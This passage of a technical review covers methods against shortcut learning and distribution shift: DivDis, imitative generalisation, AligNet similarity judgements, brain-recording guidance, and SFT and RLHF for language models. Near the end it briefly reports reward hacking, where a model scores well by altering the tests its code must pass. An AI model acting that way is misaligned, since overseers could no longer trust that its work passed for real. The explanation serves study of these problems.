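Lee and colleagues took several datasets and removed every training example that contradicted the shortcut, so that the shortcut predicted all the remaining labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy on three of these datasets. In the celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise a slightly open mouth, and the shortcut was lipstick.

| Method | Waterbirds | Open mouth | Sentence pairs |
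|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| ERM | 7.0% | 57.0% | 22.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 26.5% | 51.2% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% | 39.8% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 85.6% | 71.5% |

DivDis used two heads, unlabelled target images and 16 target labels. The other methods used no target data in training, and Just Train Twice and group DRO had no rare groups to give more weight to. ERM's 7.0% on Waterbirds is also far below the 46.4% and 38.4% that other researchers measured without mismatched training images.

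A fairer comparison gave every method some labelled target images. On Waterbirds and a celebrity dataset, DivDis with 4 labels did better than either ERM or last-layer refitting with 128 labels. The diversity penalty was essential. When the researchers trained two ordinary networks without it and used labels to pick the better one, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 36.0%.

DivDis did not always outperform other methods. When the task was to recognise wavy hair and the shortcut was high cheekbones, it reached 67.1%, below ERM (71.9%) and group DRO (83.7%). On the usual hair-colour dataset, where some training images contradict the shortcut, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice. Without group labels for choosing the settings, however, Just Train Twice fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

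Two tests used medical images with natural shifts. On tissue slides from a new hospital, DivDis was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data. The second test was detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain to treat it, and a network can learn to detect the drain instead. For patients without a drain, who still need a diagnosis, DivDis raised AUC only from 0.717 to 0.737. To get this result, the researchers also balanced the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which is possible only if someone already suspects the shortcut.

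### Other ways to make models differ

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, had proposed a method that needs no target data during training. It trains a collection of classifiers on the same examples and penalises pairs whose outputs respond to the same changes in the input features. For two classifiers $g_1$ and $g_2$, the penalty at a training example with features $h$ is the dot product of their gradients:

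$$\nabla_h g_1(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_2(h)$$

If classifiers agree on an example but have different gradients there, their answers will diverge as the input moves away from it. Information about the target distribution is needed only after training, to choose between the classifiers. Either a small set of labelled target examples or an expert who inspects what each classifier relies on would be enough.

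Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a small photograph. In the training set, each picture alone was enough to predict the label. Ordinary networks always used the digit and scored at chance on the other three, even with popular techniques for improving generalisation.

Lee and colleagues ran DivDis on the same collages. For each picture, the table gives the accuracy of whichever model or head used it best. The top row gives the accuracy a network of this kind can reach when only that picture predicts the label.

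| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one picture predicts the label | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |

DivDis needs fewer parameters, because its heads share every layer except the last. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the gradient penalty stopped working when its models shared parameters in this way, or when the images were larger. But with up to 96 separate models, the penalty did better than DivDis on the original collages.

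*Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced another method, D-BAT, at about the same time as DivDis. It trains models one after another to agree on the training data and disagree on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Like DivDis, it can handle shortcuts that predict every training label. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues note in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) that training models to disagree on supplied OOD examples takes a lot of computation.

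*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that diversification methods are highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data. It defines the spurious ratio of a shortcut as the share of examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer. A ratio of 1 means that the shortcut is always right, 0.5 that it is uninformative in a two-class task, and 0 that it is always wrong.

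The DivDis loss penalises mutual information between the heads' predictions on the target data. Suppose one head classifies birds perfectly and the other classifies backgrounds perfectly. If the background matches the bird in half of the target images, the mutual information is zero, and this pair is ideal under the loss. If it matches in 80% of them, the mutual information is about 0.19 nats, so the loss pushes the heads away from this pair, even though people would want to compare these two rules. A method that rewards disagreement directly would favour this pair most if the background never matched. Either method can therefore miss the pair when the shortcut still works on most of the target data.

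### Concept extrapolation

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding a set of concepts that fit the training data but disagree on only some of the unlabelled inputs. This should suit target data in which the core feature and the shortcut still usually occur together. ACE stands for "algorithm for concept extrapolation". Extrapolating a concept means extending it from the cases that defined it to cases where its meaning is unclear.

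*CoinRun*, an earlier paper from the company Aligned AI, applied ACE to the game in which agents learn to run to the end of the level instead of looking for the coin. The paper presents its ACE agent as evidence that an agent can extend an underdefined goal correctly. The game is an easy case, though, because it has two obvious candidate goals, and any level with the coin somewhere other than the end distinguishes them. A goal such as "be helpful" could extend to new situations in many more ways, and some of the differences might not appear in any available example.

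### When the right rule is missing

Labels can only identify the best of the candidates. If none of the heads has learned the core feature, the error on the target distribution stays at or above

$$\min_i R_Q(f_i)$$

however many labels people provide for the choice. The collages show how this can happen. Of the four DivDis heads, the best at using the photograph scored 53.4%, barely above chance, although a network could reach 68.7%. If the photograph were the core feature, choosing between the heads would be almost pointless.

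The labels can at least suggest when no head has learned the intended rule. When two heads disagree in a two-class task, one of them must be right. If one head follows the digit, the other follows the house number and the true label depends on the photograph, each head will be right in about half of the cases where they disagree. An even split therefore suggests that neither rule is the intended one. With more heads, the sign is that even the best one gets many of the labelled images wrong. The developers could then train more heads, or use the new labels as training data.

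### Learning the prior

DivDis still requires someone who can label a few target inputs correctly. For some questions, such as forecasts about the coming years, nobody can do this yet. *Learning the prior*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2020), proposes a way to use human judgement even then. A prior is a degree of belief in a hypothesis before seeing the data. Christiano argues that neural networks have a strange prior, which depends on details of training and can lead them to generalise in undesirable ways. His proposal aims to replace this prior with a human one.

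*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version of the method and its purpose. People may one day have to supervise models that know much more than they do. They can train such a model on questions they can answer, but the important questions may be ones they can't. Answering as well as possible and answering as a human would both fit every training example, so the model might learn to answer as a human would, even where it has the information to give a better answer.

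Let $D$ be the labelled training set, which is too large for people to study themselves, and let $D'$ be the unlabelled target set. Let $z$ be a text that explains how to label the inputs. The procedure is as follows:

1. People judge how plausible various texts $z$ are, and a model learns to predict their judgements, written $\log P_H(z)$.
2. People label inputs as if $z$ were true, and a second model learns to predict the probability $P_H(y\mid x,z)$ that they assign to each label.
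3. A search uses both models to find the best text:

$$z^*=\arg\max_z\;\Big[\log P_H(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_H(y\mid x,z)\Big]$$

4. People read $z^*$ and use it to label a random sample of $D'$.
5. A third model learns to imitate these labels and then labels the rest of $D'$.

Nobody checks the labels for $D'$ against the truth. Their quality depends on whether $z^*$ contains what there is to learn from $D$ and whether people can apply it.

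### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates this with photographs of dogs. The people labelling them do not know the breeds and have no guidebook. Every husky in the training set is on snow, but some in the target set are on grass. One possible $z$ is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another is that a photograph shows a husky if the lower half contains many white pixels.

The numbers below are invented. There are 100 training photographs, and a person using either text assigns a probability of 0.95 to each photograph's correct label. The log likelihood is then $100\times\ln 0.95\approx-5.1$ for both texts.

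| | Wolf-like dog | White pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Log prior | −10.0 | −25.0 |
| Log likelihood of the 100 labels | −5.1 | −5.1 |
| Total | −15.1 | −30.1 |
| Probability of "husky" for a husky on grass | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Both texts fit the training labels equally well, so which one is more probable depends on the prior. A difference of 15 in log prior makes the description of the dog $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, times as probable as the rule about pixels. People who use the description will label the husky on grass correctly, even though they have never seen a labelled example of one.

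A shortcut that fits the data better can still outweigh a strong prior. Suppose people using the description of the dog assign the correct label a probability of only 0.90, because some huskies resemble other breeds. Each photograph then favours the white-pixel rule by $\ln(0.95/0.90)\approx0.054$. After 278 photographs, this outweighs the difference of 15 in the prior. Imitative generalisation is therefore best suited to underspecified problems, and helps less when the shortcut is the better predictor in training. A longer text might avoid the problem by describing the dog and adding that the huskies in $D$ happened to be on snow.

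This method is for cases where no guide exists and the patterns are too complicated for people to find by looking at examples. Barnes admits that nobody would use it for dogs, since it would be easier to give the workers a guide to the breeds, or let them study the labelled photographs and take notes.

### The link to Bayesian updating

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is

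$$P(z\mid D)=\frac{P(z)\prod_{(x,y)\in D}P(y\mid x,z)}{P(D)}$$

if the labels are independent of one another given $z$ and the inputs. The denominator is the same for every $z$. Taking logarithms gives the quantity that the search maximises, minus a constant. So $z^*$ is the hypothesis that people would consider most probable if they could update their beliefs on the whole of $D$. The search does the part that takes too long for a person, and people supply the judgements.

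Ordinary training often has the same form. Minimising cross-entropy loss plus weight decay, $\beta\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, is equivalent to maximising a log likelihood plus a log prior of $-\beta\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. This prior makes small parameters more probable, but it isn't based on what people believe about dogs.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) adds that Christiano wanted $z$ to represent a range of beliefs with their probabilities, while the formula picks a single best hypothesis. The difference matters when several hypotheses are about equally plausible, because acting on one of them would hide the uncertainty.

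### Keeping each model within its training distribution

People make the step from $D$ (snow) to $D'$ (grass), so none of the three models has to generalise from one to the other. The third model learns from a random sample of $D'$ and labels the rest of $D'$, so its training distribution is also its target distribution. The first two predict human judgements, and the developers can ask people for more judgements about any text or input that comes up. The developers have to keep collecting them while the search runs, since it may reach texts unlike those the models learned from.

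This removes the distribution shift, but the final model can still fail. In a comment on Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo described a model that gives a catastrophic answer very rarely. Suppose it learns from 1,000 human answers, then answers 10,000 questions, and fails on average once in 10,000 answers. There is a 90% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 answers during training, but a 63% chance of at least one in the 10,000 answers that follow. Christiano agreed that training on a representative sample guarantees only good average quality, and that rare failures need a separate remedy. Like other image classifiers, the final model would also remain vulnerable to images altered to fool it.

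### Judging the probability of a long text

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people are bad at assigning priors even to simple statements, and that this is the main reason they need science. Barnes replied that science mostly adds data, and that scientists still use a prior when they prefer a simple theory to a complicated one that fits the data equally well. AI could also help people make these judgements, and people could adopt the network's prior if they concluded it was better than their own.

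Long texts are a harder problem. If $z$ consists of 1,000 independent statements, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability that all are true is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. Real statements are not independent, and people would have to account for that. *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) gives the example of four slightly different sentences about huskies looking like wolves, followed by a sentence about tomatoes being red. Suppose each has a probability of 0.9. The four husky sentences are true or false together, so their joint probability is also about 0.9, and adding the tomato sentence lowers it to about 0.8. Someone who treated all five as independent would get 0.59.

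When people judge only a few statements at a time, their judgments may not determine how probable all the statements are together. *Notes on Learning the Prior* demonstrates this with a four-sided die. The events "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" each have a probability of 1/2. Each pair occurs together with a probability of 1/4, and so do all three, when the die shows 1. If "2 or 3" replaces the third event, the probabilities of the single events and the pairs stay the same, but all three can never occur together. A person who judged only pairs of statements therefore could not distinguish a fairly plausible text from an impossible one.

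Barnes's reply is that people may only need to judge whether a change makes $z$ more or less plausible. If two texts share the statements $r$ and differ only in that one contains $s$ and the other $s'$, then

$$\frac{P(r,s)}{P(r,s')}=\frac{P(s\mid r)}{P(s'\mid r)}$$

and nobody has to work out the probability of $r$. This makes the task easier, but the person still has to consider $s$ in the light of everything else in $z$. Irving and colleagues hope that judgements about small sets of statements will be accurate enough if developers learn when they fail and leave a margin for error. They have no worked-out method for doing this.

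### Knowledge that does not fit into a readable text

To compete with ordinary training, $z$ has to contain whatever useful knowledge a network would extract from $D$. Christiano later wrote that $z^*$ would probably be about as large as the network's parameters and might have to look a lot like them. If $z^*$ had one word for each of ResNet-50's 25 million parameters, reading it at 250 words a minute would take about 1,700 hours. Some of the knowledge, such as the exact combination of textures that separates two similar breeds, may not correspond to any words.

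One possible solution is for people to read only the parts of $z$ relevant to their question. AI systems could find these parts, or two systems could debate what $z$ implies while a person judges. This seems workable for labelling a photograph of a dog, which might require only the passages about similar dogs. It is less promising for evaluating the prior, which depends on all of $z$.

Another option is to let $z$ be a neural network and use interpretability tools, which put a network's internal workings into terms people can understand. The proposal then resembles an older idea, microscope AI, in which people train a network and study it to find out what it has learned. Most of the difficulty then lies in the interpretability tools.

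A simpler alternative would be to train a model to predict the answers and explain its predictions, and to penalise explanations that seem suspicious. But Barnes points out that nothing would make the explanation match the reasoning behind the prediction. In imitative generalisation, people use $z$ to predict the answers, so a text that sounds sensible but does not help them predict gets a low likelihood.

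### Searching for the text

Gradient descent cannot search for a text, because a text consists of separate words and there are no points between "fluffy" and "white" at which to measure the loss. Trying texts at random is impractical, since even ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form $10^{40}$ sequences. Using a neural network for $z$ instead of a text would provide gradients, but $z$ would be harder to read.

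Language models can now generate and revise readable hypotheses, which should make the search much easier than it was when Christiano and Barnes wrote. But the candidates would reflect the language model's own prior, and, as with DivDis, people could choose only from the rules it generated.

Barnes described imitative generalisation as more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and neither Barnes nor Christiano presented an implementation. In 2022, *Notes on Learning the Prior* still treated it as a theoretical idea, and quoted Barnes saying on a 2021 podcast that the researchers had nothing in mind that "actually seems like it would work". The case for imitative generalisation therefore rests on argument, whereas DivDis has experimental results, though mostly for image classifiers with a single known shortcut.

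## Human similarity judgements and brain recordings as training targets

Much of what people know about the visual world would be hard to write down as a text for imitative generalisation. Most people would say that a green lizard is more like a bird than like a cabbage, but few could list everything behind that judgement. Training can use such judgements directly to shape a network's representation of an image (the features it passes to its last layer). People can supply these judgements without knowing the network's eventual task or the shortcuts in its training data.

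### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. The choice also identifies the most similar pair. THINGS, a public dataset, contains 4.7 million such choices, made by 12,340 people about images of 1,854 objects. Those objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so the choices cover fewer than one in 200 of them.

A network can do the same task without further training. If $x_i$ is its representation of image $i$, the similarity of two images is the dot product $S_{ij}=x_i^\top x_j$, and the odd one out is the image outside the most similar pair. Random guessing would match a third of people's choices. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found that a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs matched only 34.9%.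 Because people also disagree with one another, no model can match more than about 66.67% of their choices.

### AligNet

Muttenthaler and colleagues' method, AligNet, uses judgements about fewer than 2,000 images to label triplets drawn from more than a million:

1. **Estimate people's uncertainty.** A single choice does not reveal how close the decision was. A statistical model fitted to all the choices therefore estimates the probability that people would pick each pair as the most similar.
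2. **Fit a teacher.** The teacher is SigLIP, a network trained on images and captions like CLIP. The researchers leave its parameters unchanged and fit a linear map, $x'=Wx+b$, so that the transformed representations reproduce the estimated probabilities. A penalty keeps $W$ close to a plain rescaling, to preserve what the teacher already represents about closely related images.
3. **Generate triplets.** The researchers cluster the ImageNet training images by the teacher's representations. They then draw ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another.
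4. **Label the triplets.** The teacher's similarities give a probability for each pair.
5. **Fine-tune other models.** These models, the students, learn to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Another penalty keeps their parameters close to the pretrained values.

The linear map raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the ceiling.

To turn similarities into probabilities, AligNet uses

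$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}+e^{S_{ik}/\tau}+e^{S_{jk}/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how even the probabilities are. If $p$ is the teacher's probability for a pair and $q$ the student's, the loss for one triplet is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\sum p\ln(p/q)$ over the three pairs. It is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

The table works through one triplet with invented similarities, already divided by the temperature.

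| Most similar pair | Odd one out | Teacher's similarity | $p$ | Student's similarity | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and bird | Cabbage | 2.0 | 0.665 | 0.5 | 0.231 |
| Lizard and cabbage | Bird | 1.0 | 0.245 | 1.5 | 0.629 |
| Bird and cabbage | Lizard | 0.0 | 0.090 | 0.0 | 0.140 |

The student groups the lizard with the cabbage, perhaps because both are green, and the loss is 0.43. The derivative of the loss with respect to each of the student's similarities is $q-p$, which gives $-0.43$, $+0.38$ and $+0.05$. Gradient descent therefore makes the lizard and the bird more similar and the other two pairs less similar. A plain label would only identify the cabbage as the odd one out, whereas the probabilities also show that the lizard is more like the cabbage than the bird is.

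### Broad categories

Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that vision models capture fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, but not broad ones, such as that between animals and plants. Ordinary classification training does little to teach the broad distinctions, because cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss therefore penalises confusing a lizard with a cabbage as much as confusing it with another kind of lizard.

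To test this, they collected a new dataset, Levels, with odd-one-out choices from 473 people. The table shows how often the ImageNet classifier picked the same image as the majority, before and after fine-tuning with AligNet. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Images in the triplet | Before | After | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36.1% | 67.7% | 61.9% |
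| All from one category | 46.0% | 60.0% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 88.7% | 94.0% | 89.2% |

A model can score above the last column because predicting the majority's choice is easier than getting one person to agree with that choice every time. The improvement was largest for broad categories, as the researchers expected. But most of the original models also matched people poorly on images from a single category, so they were better at finding the boundaries between classes than at making fine distinctions generally.

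Fine-tuning also reorganised the representations. In the original classifier, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards they were closer to other animals.

### Accuracy on new and shifted data

The researchers then trained a new last layer on each model's fixed representations. With one labelled example per class, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. For DINOv2, a model pretrained without labels, accuracy at recognising pet breeds rose to 2.7 times its original value.

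AligNet also improved every model on the four BREEDS benchmarks, which test subpopulation shift. For example, a classifier might learn the class "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. However, the BREEDS classes and AligNet's triplets both come from ImageNet, so the fine-tuning could already have taught the models that poodles resemble schnauzers. This makes BREEDS an easier test than one with unfamiliar kinds of dog.

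Accuracy on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A rose by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5. It rose by an average of only 1.8 points on corrupted images and 1.4 on drawings, sculptures and similar renditions, and SigLIP models got slightly worse at both. SigLIP 2, which has stronger pretraining, gained almost nothing on these ImageNet variants and sometimes lost accuracy.

Broad pretraining can make a much larger difference. The ImageNet classifier scored 15.2% on ImageNet-A with AligNet, while a CLIP model of the same size scored 50.0% in an earlier survey.

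### Human knowledge or a good teacher

SigLIP learned from far more images than some of its students did, so the students might have improved just by copying it. Muttenthaler and colleagues checked this by repeating the procedure without the human judgements, using the teacher's original similarities. The table shows agreement with people on triplets from three different categories. CapPa is a model pretrained to write captions.

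| Student | Original | Teacher without human judgements | Full AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| CapPa | 43.0% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| SigLIP (smaller version) | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

The human data clearly made the representations more human-like. DINOv2 improved only with human judgements, although nearly two thirds of the ImageNet classifier's improvement came without them. The human data had a much smaller effect on one-shot accuracy. Most of the gain in accuracy remained when the teacher had no human data, but adding the data raised accuracy by a small, statistically significant amount.

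The choice of triplets mattered more. Random triplets gave consistently and substantially lower one-shot accuracy than triplets drawn from clusters. Triplets based on ImageNet's class labels worked as well as those drawn from clusters, so the benefit probably came from the contrast between two related images and an unrelated one.

Fine-tuning students directly on the human judgements in THINGS was not enough either. Their one-shot accuracy on ImageNet almost always fell below the original model's. They overfitted to the 1,854 images in THINGS, even with a strong penalty on changes to their parameters. AligNet uses the judgements to change only a linear map, and trains the students on a much larger set of images.

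These comparisons measured one-shot accuracy, so they do not establish how much the human data helped on shifted data. Muttenthaler and colleagues offer indirect evidence. SigLIP improved on BREEDS after fine-tuning on labels from a transformed version of itself, so the gain could not have come from copying a stronger model. But the clustered triplets might also explain the gain.

The researchers also took 200 pairs of images on which the versions with and without human judgements disagreed most, and asked 49 people to rate how similar the contents were. The ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the similarities from the version with human judgements and −0.12 with those from the version without. The version without human judgements seemed to separate pictures of the same thing by superficial properties, such as whether they were in colour or black and white. Relying less on such properties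 could help a network avoid some shortcuts.

### Guidance from brain recordings

Neural guidance replaces people's judgements with recordings of brain activity. *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Its main data came from one person who had viewed 9,841 photographs in a scanner, most of them three times.

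A classifier needs many more images than that, so the researchers first trained a separate ResNet for each of seven visual regions to predict the region's response to a photograph. These predictors could then estimate the response to any image. Next, the researchers trained a classifier with two heads on a shared body. One head predicts the class and the other predicts the brain response. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the loss is

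$$\ell\big(f_{\text{class}}(x),y\big)+\alpha\,\big\lVert f_{\text{brain}}(x)-g(x)\big\rVert^2$$

where $g(x)$ is the estimated response and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the guidance. Both heads use the same features, so the second term pushes the shared body to represent what the brain region represents.

Shao and colleagues tested the classifiers with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to make a network misclassify it. All seven guided networks kept more of their accuracy than the unguided ones. Guidance from later stages of visual processing, which respond to whole objects, generally helped more than guidance from early stages, which respond to details such as edges. The order was the same with other attacks, with a set of smaller photographs, and when the researchers reused the features to write captions. The guided networks also relied more on shape and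 less on texture.

Several controls suggest that the content of the recordings mattered. Guidance from an untrained predictor, or from estimated responses to the wrong images, left networks about as vulnerable as no guidance. Stronger weight decay also made networks smoother and more robust, but it did not make them rely on shape as much. However, the main experiments used only 50 ImageNet classes. The region that helped most also had the cleanest recordings, so the ranking of the regions may partly reflect data quality.

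Earlier studies found mixed results with such controls. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) found that recordings from monkeys improved robustness to 9 of 14 kinds of image corruption, and that shuffled recordings did not help. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019), shuffled data helped somewhat, though less than real data. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) reports that shuffled recordings were as good as real ones for ordinary accuracy, but real ones gave more protection against attacks. Some of the benefit may therefore come from adding a second training target of any kind.

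Adversarial training is a more direct defence, which trains a network on attacked images. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) compared it with neural guidance in a simulation, using a robust network in place of the brain. Under attack, a student trained only on labels was right 45% of the time. Matching the robust network's internal similarities raised this to 62%, but adversarial training raised it to 68%. Using both added at most one point. In a second simulation, with small photographs, the benefit of matching shrank and then disappeared as the researchers added noise to the robust network's activity. Real brain recordings are noisy, and most studies of neural guidance compare it only with networks that have no defence.

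Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes often does not carry over to natural shifts, so these results do not show that brain data help with natural shifts such as images from a new hospital.

### Brain-like models and robustness

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 models and found only a weak relationship between a model's similarity to human brains or behaviour and its robustness to adversarial attacks. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness, and similarity to human behaviour explained about 7% for the weakest attack. These results do not rule out a benefit from human guidance, because the models differed in many other ways. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that models that generalise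 better also resemble the human visual cortex more closely, but for the same reason this does not show that one causes the other.

Fine-tuning experiments give better evidence about cause. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine AligNet models with the models they were fine-tuned from. The AligNet models better predicted activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, with an average correlation of 0.404 compared with 0.352. So training on similarity judgements made the models somewhat more brain-like, even though it used no brain recordings.

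### Predicting how people learn

A more human-like representation might also predict how people learn something new. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) tested this with 86 pretrained models and two tasks.

In the first task, 91 people delivered pictured objects to one of two dinosaurs. For some participants, one dinosaur liked metallic things and the other did not, while for others the rule concerned food or animals. Participants had to work out the rule from feedback over 120 trials. In the second task, 82 people repeatedly chose between two images, whose rewards depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related they were. No participant saw the same image twice, so remembering earlier answers was not enough.

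For each model, the researchers fitted a simple linear learner to its representations of the images a participant had already seen, then used its prediction for the next trial to predict the participant's choice. Their measure was

$$R^2=1-\frac{L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{random}}}$$

where $L$ is the negative log likelihood of the choices. A model that predicts no better than chance scores 0. CLIP models predicted people best in both tasks.

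The study included three sets of human-aligned models. Harmonization trains a network to rely on the parts of an image that people find important, which is similar to correcting shortcuts with masks. DreamSim fine-tunes on similarity judgements about synthetic images. gLocal fits a linear map to the THINGS choices and is a forerunner of AligNet's teacher. None of the three consistently improved predictions of people's choices, and DreamSim made the predictions worse.

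This does not contradict the results for AligNet, which Demircan and colleagues did not test. AligNet's benchmarks count correct answers, while Demircan and colleagues measured how well a model predicts people's answers, including their mistakes. A representation that helps a learner find the rule faster than people do could lead to more correct answers but predict people's answers less well. Harmonization and gLocal did raise average accuracy in the learning tasks.

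Still, the result suggests that human-likeness is not a single property. The rules in both tasks came from features derived from the THINGS choices, which should have favoured gLocal, yet even gLocal helped only some models. Models that agreed more with people's odd-one-out choices tended to be better at predicting how people learned (a correlation of 0.54), but models that agreed more with people about which parts of an image matter tended to be worse at it (−0.48). Training a network to rely on the same pixels as people may therefore not teach it to group objects as they do.

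### When human similarity is the wrong target

Fitting broad human judgements can remove distinctions that a task needs. When Muttenthaler and colleagues applied only the linear map to a small ImageNet classifier, its agreement with people on images from a single category fell from 51.3% to 43.4%. The full AligNet method avoided this drop, but its targets still come from people's general impressions. Edible and poisonous mushrooms can look almost the same to most people, and a model that learned to represent them that way would be worse at telling them apart. Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that similarity judgements may vary between individuals and cultures, and that human judgement has flaws a technical system should not always copy.

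Similarity also depends on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with images of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With a picture of a deer as context, people chose the canoe as the odd one out, because the other two images contain animals. A model without the context chose the dog, because the other two contain vehicles. AligNet gives each pair of images one fixed similarity, so it cannot represent both groupings.

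Born and colleagues instead calculate the similarity as $x_i^\top A_c\,x_j$, where a small network computes the matrix $A_c$ from the context image $c$, so the context changes how much each feature counts. Accuracy at predicting people's choices rose by up to 15% over a model that ignored the context, and AligNet models improved too. They did not test whether the method also improves accuracy on shifted data.

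The Waterbirds dataset shows why the context people are given could matter when their similarity judgements are used to reduce shortcut learning. Shown a gull on water, a gull on land and a sparrow on land, someone might pick the sparrow as the odd one out because of its species, or the gull on water because of its background. Both choices are reasonable, but training on the one based on background would reinforce the shortcut of classifying birds by background. To reliably get judgements based on species, researchers would have to tell people that the task is about birds.

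## Demonstrations, preferences and rewards for language models

The best reply to a chatbot user depends on context, as does the odd one out among three pictures, and many requests have no single right answer. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Afterwards, people can write responses for the model to imitate, compare the responses it produces, or set up a program that scores them.

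### Demonstrations

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good responses to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate them. For a prompt $x$ and a response made up of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the next token. This is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier, with one class for each token in the vocabulary.

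During training on demonstrations, the model always continues text that a person wrote. In use, it continues its own text, so after an early mistake it has to continue text unlike any in the demonstrations. If each token had a 1% chance of being such a mistake, only 37% of 100-token responses would contain none. Demonstrators may also know things that the model does not. A model that learns to imitate their precise citations may start to invent citations on topics it knows little about.

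### Reward models

People can often recognise a good response more easily than they can write one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score $r(x,y)$. The predicted probability that a rater prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is

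$$P(a\succ b\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training raises the probability of the choices the raters made.

The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (RL) makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before RL, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

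$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The best solution multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

A reward model can learn shortcuts like any other classifier. If raters preferred longer responses because these contained more information, the reward model may reward length itself. RL makes such errors worse, because it trains the model towards high-scoring responses, including those that score highly by mistake. Suppose a useless kind of response makes up 0.1% of the original model's output, and the reward model scores it 5 points above everything else. Its share rises to 13% with $\beta=1$, and to 96% with $\beta=0.5$. RL therefore creates its own distribution shift, towards text unlike the responses that raters compared. Collecting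 new comparisons of the current model's responses reduces the problem, but takes more of the raters' time.

For mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer, so developers don't need a reward model. Training with such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The checks can be incomplete, which allows reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task, for example by altering the tests that its code has to pass.

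### Generalisation and diversity

Kirk and colleagues compared imitation (SFT) with RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). In one experiment, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. RLHF generalised better than SFT, and its advantage grew as the test inputs became less like the training data, but the RLHF models' responses to the same prompt were much less varied.

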